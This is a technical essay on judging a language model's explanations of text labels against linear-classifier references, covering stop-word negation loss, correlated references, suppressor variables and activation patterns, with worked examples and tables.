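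*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction even without a penalty. Gradient descent changes the coefficients in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data the loss can always fall further, so the coefficients grow without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of such training as mostly growth in the length of the coefficient vector, with a slow rotation towards the SVM's direction.

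The rotation is very slow. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance to the SVM's direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that other training algorithms, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

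### Does the limit apply to TF-IDF text?

Text is often separable because it has so many features. The scikit-learn guide *Feature extraction* estimates that 10,000 short texts, such as emails, contain about 100,000 different words, and word pairs add many more. If every training text contains a word or pair that occurs in no other text, a classifier can separate the collection using those features alone. Rosset and colleagues call separability a mild assumption when the number of features is very large.

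Dropping rare words, a common way to keep the vocabulary small, can prevent separation because it removes the features that make separation easy. Patil filtered the vocabulary but doesn't report a threshold. Separation is also impossible if two texts have identical features but different labels. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", which become the same list of numbers when single words are the only features.

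Even on separable text, classifiers trained with ordinary settings stay well short of the limit. TF-IDF gives every text a length of 1, so if no two training texts share a word and the classifier has no bias term, the formula for w under logistic regression reduces to m = C/(1 + eᵐ), where m is each text's margin. With scikit-learn's default of C = 1, the margin is 0.40, which gives a training text a predicted probability of only 0.60. A margin of 5 would require a C of about 750. Real texts share words, which makes larger margins possible at the same C, but the default penalty still has a substantial effect.

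Tuning the penalty doesn't remove it either. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, searched a wide range of values for their SVMs and chose a C between 1 and 5. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004), in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, observed that users commonly kept the default and argued that the choice can be critical. Soudry and colleagues note that logistic regression with a penalty that doesn't vanish is generally not a maximum-margin classifier.

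For collections with more than two labels, Rosset and colleagues extend their proof to versions of logistic regression and the SVM that compare all the classes at once. Some programs instead train a separate classifier for each class against all the others. If Patil's software used one scheme for logistic regression and the other for the SVM, the two references might not share a limit on AG News or WikiOntology.

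The theorems show that the loss function is a minor difference between Patil's two references, since its effect disappears at either extreme of the penalty. The references were still different classifiers, as the 72 percent rise in Δ* on AG News shows. The coverage scores suggest that the difference was small for most of the news items. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, supporting coverage was 0.534 with logistic regression and 0.542 with the SVM. When it was wrong, the figures were 0.472 and 0.413, so nearly all of the difference comes from about 1,100 items the model mislabelled. Similar averages could still come from different words, and reporting how many of the top five words the two references share would show whether they do.

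### How "not good" becomes "good"

Preprocessing can remove evidence before either classifier receives the text. Patil's preprocessing removed stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that supposedly carry little information. Stop word lists often include negations. The English list from the Snowball stemming project, for example, contains "no", "nor" and "not".

Patil's word pairs should preserve negations such as "not good", but whether they do depends on the order of the two steps. In scikit-learn's source code, the function that builds the pairs removes the stop words first and then joins whatever words are left. By default the software also ignores one-letter words, so with a list like Snowball's the processing looks like this:

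| Step | "a good plot" | "not a good plot" |
|---|---|---|
| Split into words | good, plot | not, good, plot |
| Remove stop words | good, plot | good, plot |
| Add pairs | good, plot, good plot | good, plot, good plot |

The two phrases have opposite meanings but identical features. Without stop-word removal, the second would have produced the pair "not good". According to scikit-learn's *CountVectorizer* page, the software removes stop words only if the user requests it, so Patil must have chosen this step. He doesn't say which stop-word list he used, but if it contained "not", neither reference could have had a coefficient for "not good".

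Suppose a review calls a film "not good", and DeepSeek-R1 correctly labels the review negative and quotes the phrase. Both references treat "good" as evidence for the positive label, so under either one the explanation is scored as mentioning a contradicting word. Their agreement is not evidence that this is the right way to score the explanation.

Contractions leave some traces of negation. The default software splits words at the apostrophe, so "isn't good" becomes "isn" and "good". If "isn" is not on the stop-word list, the pair "isn good" may get a negative coefficient. Both classifiers would learn from the same fragment.

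Removing stop words also creates pairs of words that weren't adjacent in the review. For example, "a waste of time" becomes "waste time", which is probably a strong sign of a negative review. Patil's program looks for the two words next to each other in the explanation, so an explanation that quotes "a waste of time" gets no credit for the pair unless the program also removes stop words from explanations. Patil doesn't mention that step. Without it, coverage would be lower with both references.

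Synonyms cause a different problem. "Dull", "tedious" and "soporific" are unrelated columns in the table of features, so the classifiers have to learn each one from the training reviews that contain it. The formula for w limits the coefficient of a rare word. Suppose "soporific" appears in a single training review, with a TF-IDF value of 0.2. No text's pull can exceed 1, so with C = 1 the word's coefficient can't exceed 0.2 in size in either classifier, however strongly negative the word is. If the word appears in no training review, both classifiers ignore it.

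Word pairs also can't connect words that are far apart. In "nothing in the second hour is funny", no pair contains both "nothing" and "funny", even if the software keeps every word. The scikit-learn guide says that counting words or short sequences destroys most of a document's inner structure and most of the meaning that structure carries.

### How many references are two references?

Statistics has a standard way of counting correlated measurements. Suppose n references each give an estimate of the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

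σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of references:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation of errors | Two references | Five references | As many as you like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.9, a second reference adds only a twentieth of what an independent one would. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, since the effective number of independent references cannot exceed 1/ρ.

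The formula uses the correlation between the references' errors, which can be very different from the correlation between their scores. Two excellent references would agree on nearly every text because both were right, and their few errors might be unrelated. Two poor ones might agree just as often because they made the same mistakes. Comparing the two references' scores can't distinguish these cases, which requires a better standard than either, such as careful human marking of a sample of texts.

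Patil's results therefore don't give us a value of ρ, and 0.9 is an illustration. We can split each reference's error into a part that comes from what the references share and a part that comes from its own loss and penalty. If the parts are unrelated, ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. At 0.9, nine tenths of the error variance would come from shared sources such as lost negations, missing synonyms and quirks of the training set.

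The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. Averaging more references does not remove a flaw that pushes every reference in the same direction, such as a signing rule that produces a positive asymmetry by itself.

### An early comparison of models with different inputs

Lai and colleagues measured how much different kinds of models agree on which words matter. The study is from 2019 and its neural networks are tiny compared with DeepSeek-R1, but it included both classifiers that use word counts and networks that process words in order.

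The study used three tasks with two labels each: classifying 12,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and classifying 1,200 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Two of the models were linear SVMs with different penalties. The ℓ₂ penalty is the usual one on squared coefficients, while the ℓ₁ penalty is on absolute values and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. XGBoost adds up many decision trees. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word, and BERT is an early transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

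| Accuracy (%) | Yelp | SST | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ₂) | 92.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| SVM (ℓ₁) | 91.5 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| XGBoost | 88.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

For each text, Lai and colleagues listed each model's most important words and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number of different words across the two. Two ten-word lists that share five words contain fifteen different words, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

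The study prints the top ten words for one Yelp review, in which a customer praises a burrito restaurant. The similarities for that review can be worked out from the lists:

| Pair of models | Each model's own importance scores | LIME for both models |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ₂) and XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM (ℓ₂) and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.33 | 0.25 |
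| SVM (ℓ₂) and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In this review, the SVM and BERT share only the word "quick". One review proves little, but this one largely matches the study's average results. On Yelp, the two SVMs had the most similar top-ten lists when each model used its own importance scores. SVM and XGBoost were more similar to each other than to the neural networks, whichever method supplied the scores.

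The most similar pair had the same features and loss, and differed only in the penalty. Patil's pair had the same features but different losses. We should therefore expect two linear classifiers to have similar important words, whether or not those words matter to a neural network. The similarity between the SVM and BERT was 0.05, so the words that are important to a linear classifier may not be the ones that are important to a neural network.

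The study can't show that shared features caused the agreement, because the models differed in more than their features. SVM and XGBoost received word counts and the networks received sequences, but the models also belonged to different families. When each model supplied its own scores, those scores also measured different things. The SVM's scores were absolute coefficients, XGBoost's were the average reduction in training loss when a tree split on the word, and the two networks' were attention values, the weights a network gives words when it combines them.

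Using LIME for every model removes the last difference, which is how feature importance is scored. In Lai and colleagues' results, this generally made the models' important features more similar, though SVM and XGBoost remained the most similar of the pairs compared this way. Part of the disagreement between models therefore came from using different scoring methods. This effect can be large. For the burrito review, the SVM's own top ten features and LIME's top ten for the same SVM have a similarity of 0.33, no higher than that between the SVM and the LSTM. Separating the other two causes would require a further test, such as training a linear classifier on features that preserve word order.

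Lai and colleagues had expected two models to share more of their important words when they gave a text the same label than when they gave it different labels. This generally held on SST, but it didn't hold on the fake reviews with any scoring method, or on Yelp with LIME. So two references that predict the same label may still have relied on different words.

Similarity also tended to fall as texts got longer (Yelp reviews averaged 135 words and punctuation marks, and SST sentences 20). If the same holds for Patil's references, they would share fewer top words on film reviews than on news items, and a result on IMDB would depend more on which reference he used. Similarity was not drastically higher for short lists of only the strongest words than for longer lists. For the top one or two words on SST, XGBoost and the LSTM agreed less than random choices would have.

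### Equally accurate models with different evidence

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The earlier example of reviews that contain both "great" and "10/10" is a simple case.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for testing explanation methods on pictures whose informative parts are known. In one task, each picture contains either a T-shaped block near the top left or an L-shaped block near the bottom right, against a noisy background. The presence of the T is as informative as the absence of the L. One model could therefore use only the top left and another only the bottom right, and they could be equally accurate even though the Jaccard similarity between the sets of pixels they use is zero. Clark and colleagues also report that explanations varied between networks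 that performed equally well.

They argue that a model that uses only some of the informative features must count as equally correct. One of their measures allows for this by calculating the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on informative features, so an explanation that marks only the T gets a full score. Coverage instead penalizes an explanation for every reference word it leaves out. If DeepSeek-R1 bases a label on "10/10" and its explanation cites only that, coverage will be incomplete whenever the reference also includes "great".

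Similar references can hide this variety. Suppose "great" and "10/10" always occur together with the same TF-IDF value, and their coefficients in a classifier must add up to 2. The usual squared penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 if the classifier splits the weight equally, and 2² + 0² = 4 if it puts everything on one feature. Logistic regression and the SVM will therefore both split the weight equally and list the two features as equally important. They agree because of the penalty, and the data would support using either feature alone just as well.

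The ℓ₁ penalty is 2 for both options, so the classifier may keep one feature and drop the other. Rosset and colleagues likewise find that logistic regression and the SVM share a limit only if they use the same kind of penalty. In that limit, the classifier depends on the penalty but not on which of the two losses is used. The ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ SVMs that Lai and colleagues trained still had similar top words, so changing the penalty may not be enough for a demanding test.

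### When another reference adds support

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. William Wimsatt, who did much to develop the idea in the 1980s, warned that shared assumptions can make a result look robust when it isn't. His example was a set of mathematical models in evolutionary biology, which all implied that natural selection between groups rarely matters. The models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

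Any two methods that measure the same thing have something in common, so we can't require them to be fully independent. Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical criterion in 2018. A new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far, which means that we would expect a different outcome from the new method if the rival were true. For example, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, which might have meant that they were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen would have done little to settle the question. He ruled out that explanation by showing that powdered minerals, which are not alive, jiggled too.

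The same criterion shows how much evidence the SVM added. Three possible reasons for the positive asymmetry with logistic regression are that the explanations really follow the words that predict the label, that the logistic loss produced the pattern, and that the pattern follows from signing the features against the reference's own label. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the SVM would give a positive asymmetry with probability 0.95 under the first and third reasons, but only 0.2 if the logistic loss was responsible.

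| Possible reason | Before the SVM | After the SVM | After another linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations follow predictive words | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.494 |
| Peculiarity of the logistic loss | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Signing against the reference's label | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.494 |

The SVM nearly rules out the logistic loss as the reason for the agreement, which is the part of Patil's argument that holds. But the probability that explanations follow predictive words rises only from 0.40 to 0.475. Testing more linear classifiers could never raise it above 0.5, because we would expect the same results from all of them whichever of the two remaining reasons is correct.

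A reversal with the SVM would have been much more informative than agreement. The two references share almost everything, so a reversal could only have come from the loss, the penalty or the way the software handled several classes, and it would have cast doubt on Patil's general conclusion. The SVM is therefore a worthwhile check, even though agreement adds little evidence.

To get past 0.5, Patil would need a test whose expected result differs between the two remaining reasons. The easiest is to keep the original logistic regression and sign its features against DeepSeek-R1's label, which removes the asymmetry that signing alone can create. A clearly positive result would then suggest that the signing rule isn't the whole explanation, although hard texts with mixed evidence could still produce one. Handling lost negations would require a different change, such as keeping "not" in the vocabulary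 or choosing a reference classifier that takes word order into account.

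## When the coefficients themselves mislead: suppressor variables

Keeping "not" in the vocabulary would give a reference classifier better evidence, but the researcher would still have to interpret its coefficients. Patil treats a word that lowers the score for a label as evidence against that label. But a classifier can give a word a large negative coefficient even when the word is just as common in positive texts as in negative ones.

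In an invented example, half the film reviews in a collection are about *The Great Gatsby*, and half of the reviews of each film are positive. Every positive review uses "great" once as praise, no negative review does, and every review of *The Great Gatsby* also uses the word once in the film's title.

| Review | Count of "great" | Count of "gatsby" | "great" minus "gatsby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, another film | 1 | 0 | 1 |
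| Negative, another film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, *The Great Gatsby* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, *The Great Gatsby* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Gatsby" occurs in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so by itself it doesn't predict the label. The count of "great" isn't enough to predict it either, because a count of 1 can come from praise for another film or from the title in a negative review of *The Great Gatsby*. Subtracting the count of "gatsby" from the count of "great" removes the title and leaves only the praise. The best linear rule therefore gives the two words coefficients of equal size and opposite sign.

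"Gatsby" is a suppressor variable here, a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions because it cancels noise in another feature. Brain researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where a process happens in the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe how suppressor variables can make such a map misleading, and warn that a surgeon who relied on it might cut the wrong tissue.

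### The two-feature case

In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal together with the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let n be noise that is unrelated to y:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

x₁ − x₂ = y

If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 69 percent of the time. The second feature alone does no better than guessing, but a rule that combines the two with weights (1, −1) is always right.

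A suppressor's weight doesn't have to be negative, or equal in size to the other one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for the case in which both features contain normally distributed noise and only x₁ contains the label:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

Here c is the correlation between the two noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. In the heartbeat example, c is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, which gives −1. In another example from Haufe and Meinecke's paper, c is about −0.77 and s₁ is 2.6 times s₂, so the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The most accurate possible rule has these weights, so more training data would not remove them.

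Logistic regression and the linear SVM both learn such weights. The next table shows the weights they learn with the squared penalty from the previous section, using four training cases, one for each combination of y = ±1 and n = ±2. A smaller C again means a stronger penalty.

| C | Logistic regression (w₁, w₂) | Linear SVM (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.14, −0.04) | (0.35, −0.03) |
| 1 | (0.74, −0.57) | (1, −1) |
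| 100 | (3.95, −3.82) | (1, −1) |

At C = 1, the suppressor x₂ has a weight 78 percent as large as the other feature's in logistic regression, and the two weights are equally large in the SVM. A researcher who doubted the logistic regression's weight for x₂ and trained an SVM to check it would find an even larger weight relative to the other feature's.

Changing the penalty reveals more. Under a very strong penalty, a feature's weight depends only on the difference between its totals in the two classes, which is zero for the suppressor, x₂. Its weight is therefore nearly zero at C = 0.1. But both classifiers then mislabel two of the four cases, so anyone who tuned the penalty for accuracy would choose a larger C, and the suppressor would regain its weight.

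### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose a way to convert the weights into something easier to interpret. A classifier computes its output s from the features. They reverse the direction and describe the features as a product of the output:

x = a·s + ε

The vector a, the activation pattern, holds one number per feature, and ε is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with s. If we subtract the averages from all the variables, multiply both sides by s and average over the data, the ε term disappears, which leaves

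Cov(x, s) = a × Var(s)

Each feature's entry in the pattern is proportional to its covariance with the classifier's output, so the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the vector of weights.

In the two-feature case, the perfect rule's output s equals y. The covariance of x₁ with the output is Cov(y + n, y) = Var(y) = 1, and that of x₂ is Cov(n, y) = 0. The weights were (1, −1), but the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first feature contains the label.

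The original paper tests the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, a distractor 60 percent and other noise 30 percent. Over 100 datasets, the estimated maps had these correlations with the true map of the signal:

| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, ℓ₁ penalty | 0.65 |
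| Weights, ℓ₂ penalty | 0.76 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Each sensor's covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Penalties improved the weights but didn't make them reliable. The last row is a little awkward for the proposal, since a measure that needs no classifier did as well as the patterns. In fact the two are equivalent, up to scale, for a linear classifier fitted by least squares. For logistic regression and SVMs they can differ, and the four training cases show by how much. The covariance of the features with the label is always (1, 0) there. The activation patterns, scaled so that the first entry is 1, depend on the penalty:

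| C | Pattern, logistic regression | Pattern, linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0.74) | (1, 0.79) |
| 1 | (1, 0.47) | (1, 0) |
| 100 | (1, 0.11) | (1, 0) |

A heavily penalised classifier doesn't remove the noise from its output, so the output still correlates with x₂. At C = 0.1 the weights are nearly right and the pattern is misleading, while at C = 100 the pattern is nearly right and the weights are misleading. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues likewise caution that a pattern is only as good as the signal the classifier extracts.

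Converting weights to a pattern can also change their signs, which Patil's comparison needs. With logistic regression, x₂ has a negative weight but a positive entry in the pattern, so the conversion would move it from the contradicting features to the supporting ones. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its classifiers' weights in this way but uses only the absolute values, because class labels, regularisation and correlations can all affect the signs.

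For an external reference, which is supposed to describe the data, it is therefore simpler to measure how strongly each word is associated with the label. But a word can appear predictive just because it accompanies a predictive one. If "minutes" mostly occurs in reviews that also call the film dull, it will be associated with negative reviews even if "dull" provides all the evidence. The measure can also miss words that matter only in combination, so a zero association alone doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. Suppose there are four short reviews, where "good" and "not bad" are positive and "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the three words is equally common in both classes, yet together they determine the label.

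The difference between weights and patterns also matters when researchers train linear classifiers on a neural network's activations to find a direction that represents a concept. If two activations behaved like x₁ and x₂, the best direction for detecting the concept would be (1, −1), but the activations would move along (1, 0), 45 degrees away, when the concept changed. Someone adding the concept to the network's activations would therefore need (1, 0).

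### How explanation methods treat suppressors

Most explanation methods assign importance to suppressors, even when the explained model is linear. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels per dataset. The class affected two patches on the left, one above the other. A distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper-left patch and a third patch in the upper right. The upper-right pixels were therefore suppressors, useful only for removing the distractor from the upper-left patch. All pixels also contained correlated noise.

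They trained logistic regression on the images both with scikit-learn and as a single-layer neural network, then applied more than a dozen explanation methods. A pixel counted as important only if it was statistically related to the class. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which showed how well a method ranked important pixels above unimportant ones. A second measure, precision at a strict threshold, mainly penalised methods for giving high scores to unimportant pixels.

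At the strongest signal the classifiers were almost perfect, but the explanations varied widely:

- The activation pattern and PatternNet, its extension to neural networks, approached a perfect score, as did two related methods.
- Each pixel's correlation with the class came next.
- SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network layer by layer, were moderately good.
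- LIME levelled off at about 0.6, little better than guessing. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions suffer.

Permutation importance gave the suppressors in the upper right much more importance than the lower-left patch, where the signal was free of the distractor.

The winning methods had an advantage because the benchmark defines importance as association with the class, and the activation pattern measures nearly the same thing. PatternNet's explanations of single images also barely resembled those images. They mostly reproduced the general structure of the training data, which was the correct answer in this test but doesn't help much to explain a particular case.

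*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to tasks that a linear classifier can't solve. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contained T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In one task, the blocks appeared at random positions and rotations. In another, every image contained both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether the two matched. The study applied 16 methods to logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and used only models that labelled at least 80 percent of test images correctly.

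Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors for the pixels of a shape. In most settings, explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, nearly every method also did worse on these two tasks than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the model.

The comparison with the edge detector is less damaging than it sounds, because smoothing removes the sharp edges from the background and leaves the outline of the shape as almost the only edge. The drop in quality is better evidence that suppressors are a problem, although signal strength also differed between some backgrounds.

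The definition of importance also has a gap in the task with matching brightness. A pixel in the T is equally likely to be bright in either class, so by itself it has no association with the label, like the word "not" in the four short reviews. Clark and colleagues still count such pixels as important because they built the classes from them. Researchers can't identify important features this way outside an artificial dataset, because they didn't build the classes themselves.

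### Does a model use its suppressors?

One can object that a suppressor belongs in the explanation. The classifier subtracts x₂ from the score, so if someone enters x₂ as 5 when it should be 2, the score is 3 too low. An explanation that left out x₂ would be unfaithful and would hide the reason for the error.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024, revised April 2026) question whether a model "uses" a feature in such cases. They point out that the output of a perfect rule is statistically independent of the suppressor. In the original example, a faster heartbeat changes both sensor readings, and the subtraction cancels the change. x₂ would affect the output only if someone changed it while keeping x₁ fixed, which never happens in the data.

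Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the amount that is normal for the patient's age. This gives age a substantial weight, and a doctor who knows that age doesn't matter for this disease might reject a model that works well. They argue that people who use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, make discoveries or choose treatments assume that any feature marked as important is associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and, summarizing earlier proofs, report that LIME, SHAP, gradients and several other methods lack it. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough for these purposes.

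Deletion tests can't settle the matter, because they also rate suppressors as important. If the error is the squared difference between score and label, the perfect rule has zero error. With n = ±2, removing x₁ raises the error to 5 and removing x₂ raises it to 4, so the two features matter almost equally by this test.

Each side is right about a different question. With an internal reference, the question is how this model computed this score. Age changed the example patient's score, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. LIME's gold-feature test would likewise have penalized LIME for omitting a suppressor that the logistic regression used, whereas the image benchmark penalizes LIME for including one. LIME could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other while behaving the same way in both.

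The objection fails for an external reference, which is used to find the words that go with a label in the data. The explained model doesn't contain the reference's coefficients, so an explanation of its reasoning doesn't have to follow them. A large negative coefficient for "gatsby" in the reference shows how a linear classifier corrects for a title, which a language model that recognizes titles doesn't need to do.

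### Suppressors among the contradicting words

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 correctly labels a review of *The Great Gatsby* positive and explains that the reviewer considers Gatsby a triumph. "Gatsby" is a contradicting word in the reference from the start of this section, so naming the film raises the explanation's contradicting coverage. An SVM trained on the same reviews would give the same result.

Suppressors of this kind would probably not create Patil's asymmetry, though. If explanations mention film titles equally often whether the label is right or wrong, "gatsby" adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out of the difference. But if two of every five contradicting words were such suppressors, they would dilute a gap of −0.10 among the real contradicting words to −0.06. Average contradicting coverage would also be misleading, because part of it would come from words that contradict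 nothing.

It isn't clear how common such words are. The experiments described above used brain recordings and images, and Clark and colleagues mention a text benchmark for their EXACT platform only as a plan. The best evidence that the problem may often be small comes from Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* (2018). They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain, invented two experimental conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it, then trained a linear SVM and a second classifier on each version. Electrodes without the added signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and even then they were seldom among the top ten.

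Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that one can sometimes trust the weights, but that it is hard to know in advance when. Their experiment didn't vary how strongly the noise was correlated between electrodes. In the two-feature formula, that correlation determines the size of a suppressor's weight, so the result may not hold for noisier or more strongly correlated data. In text, most pairs of words are only weakly correlated, except those in titles, names and set phrases. If the result for weak signals also holds for text, the weights should be less reliable for sentiment than for topics, whose vocabulary is more distinctive.

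Comparing how often each word occurs in positive and negative training texts is enough to find possible suppressors. A word with a large coefficient but nearly equal frequencies in the two groups may be a suppressor, or it may matter in combination with other words, as "not" does. Reading some of the texts that contain the word would usually show which.

The coefficients of correlated words can mislead even if none of the words is a suppressor. Patil's word pairs make this common, because every text that contains the pair "waste time" also contains "waste" and "time". If the three features always occur together with equal TF-IDF values, the squared penalty splits the weight equally, as with "great" and "10/10", so a total of −1.8 gives each feature −0.6. An unrelated word with a coefficient of −0.7 and the same TF-IDF value then ranks above all three, although together they carry more than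 twice its weight. If all three make the top five, a single complaint takes up three of the places, and an explanation that mentions only "waste" misses two of them.

The division is also unstable when the words nearly always occur together. Suppose 100 reviews contain "waste", "time" or both, and 95 contain both with equal values. Moving 0.5 from one word's coefficient to the other's leaves the scores of those 95 reviews unchanged. The other five reviews and the penalty then determine how the two words share the weight, so a slightly different training sample could put a different word in the top five. Activation patterns don't have this problem with identical features, which have the same covariance with the output however the classifier divides the weight between them.

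## How to choose a reference and test dependence on it

Studies that compare explanations with transparent evidence differ in where the evidence comes from, which limits what they can claim.

| Comparison | Reference | Evidence | Claim it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's gold features | Internal | Words that a sparse logistic regression or a decision tree used for a review | The method finds the words a simple model used | Success may not carry over to complex models |
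| OpenXAI | Internal | Coefficients of a logistic regression | The explanation matches the model's response to a one-unit change | Coefficients ignore the values in the individual case |
| Suppressor benchmarks | None (researchers built the data) | Features with a known relation to the class | The method marks features that go with the class | Faithful mentions of suppressors count as errors |
| Patil | External | Contributions in two linear classifiers | Explanations mention words that go with the label | The references share their features, and the signing label is unclear |
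| Lai and colleagues | None (models against each other) | Top words of five models | Some models rely on more similar words than others | The models differ in several ways at once |
| SHAP values for financial tables | None (the explained model's own outputs) | Estimated effect of each feature on the language model's output | The explanation matches the model's behaviour | Long texts need too many runs |

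Only the gold-feature test, OpenXAI and the SHAP study use evidence about the explained model, so only they can support claims about faithfulness. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to claim before choosing a reference.

### Choosing the reference

An external reference can support the claim that a language model's explanations of film reviews mention words that predict sentiment. But even a very accurate one can't support the claim that the explanations report what made the model choose its labels.

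The claim also determines which sign each feature gets. An explanation justifies the explained model's label, so the supporting words should be those that raise that label's score. Assigning signs relative to the true label or the reference's own prediction can by itself create an asymmetry.

The reference has to be good at the task, and readers can check this only if they know its accuracy on texts it didn't train on. Patil gives no accuracy for either classifier. A study should report the reference's accuracy both overall and on the items that the explained model gets wrong, because Δ* compares correct predictions with incorrect ones. A reference that labels 92 percent of all news items correctly may do much worse on the items that the explained model gets wrong. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, logistic regression with TF-IDF features, trained on about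 400 online comments, picked the right emotion out of seven only 31.3 percent of the time, and such a reference would often put a word on the wrong side.

The reference should also score only texts it was not trained on. If "soporific" occurs in only one training review, its coefficient comes from that review's label, so scoring the same review would treat the label as evidence about the word. When labelled texts are scarce, one can split them into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

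Both models need to use the same labels and the same kind of text, as Patil's did. A reference trained on another newspaper's sections might label a software company's profit warning Technology when its AG News label is Business.

The reference's top words should not depend on which texts are in the training set. Suppose a researcher retrains the reference on 100 resampled training sets. For one review, "dull" is in the top five every time and "minutes" is there 45 times. Whether an explanation gets credit for mentioning "minutes" then depends on which training set the researcher used. The researcher could keep only words that make the list in at least 80 runs, or weight each word by how often it does. Words that nearly always occur together, such as "waste" and "time", are better treated as one feature.

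The features must also be ones that a person could name in an explanation. A classifier that uses sequences of letters can be accurate, but nobody explains a label by citing a sequence such as "ull e". Scoring each text as if it were its own explanation is a useful check on the matching. Every reference feature comes from the text, so coverage should be 1, and a lower score means the matching is faulty. Patil's matching rule would probably fail this check on word pairs created by removing stop words, such as "waste time".

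### From small changes to large ones

A second reference is useful if it could give a different result when some rival explanation is true. The changes below are ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Change | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Training sample | A few training texts produced the result |
| Penalty | The strength or kind of penalty picked the words |
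| Loss | The result is peculiar to the logistic or hinge loss |
| Stop words and word pairs | Lost negations and broken phrases produced it |
| Feature unit | It holds only for particular words, not for their synonyms |
| Model family | It comes from adding up words separately |
| Evidence from no classifier | It comes from how classifiers use the text |

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this order in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, a reanalysis of a study of German politicians' language. The original study used a language model to find statements that express communion, roughly a concern for others, and found more of them among parties on the left. Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis in 960 ways, varying stemming, capital letters and stop words for SVMs, and also using fine-tuned encoders and four other language models. The choice of algorithm affected the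 estimates more than most other choices did, and two of the language models gave consistently much lower estimates than the other algorithms. The result is only suggestive here because the outcome was a regression slope, not coverage.

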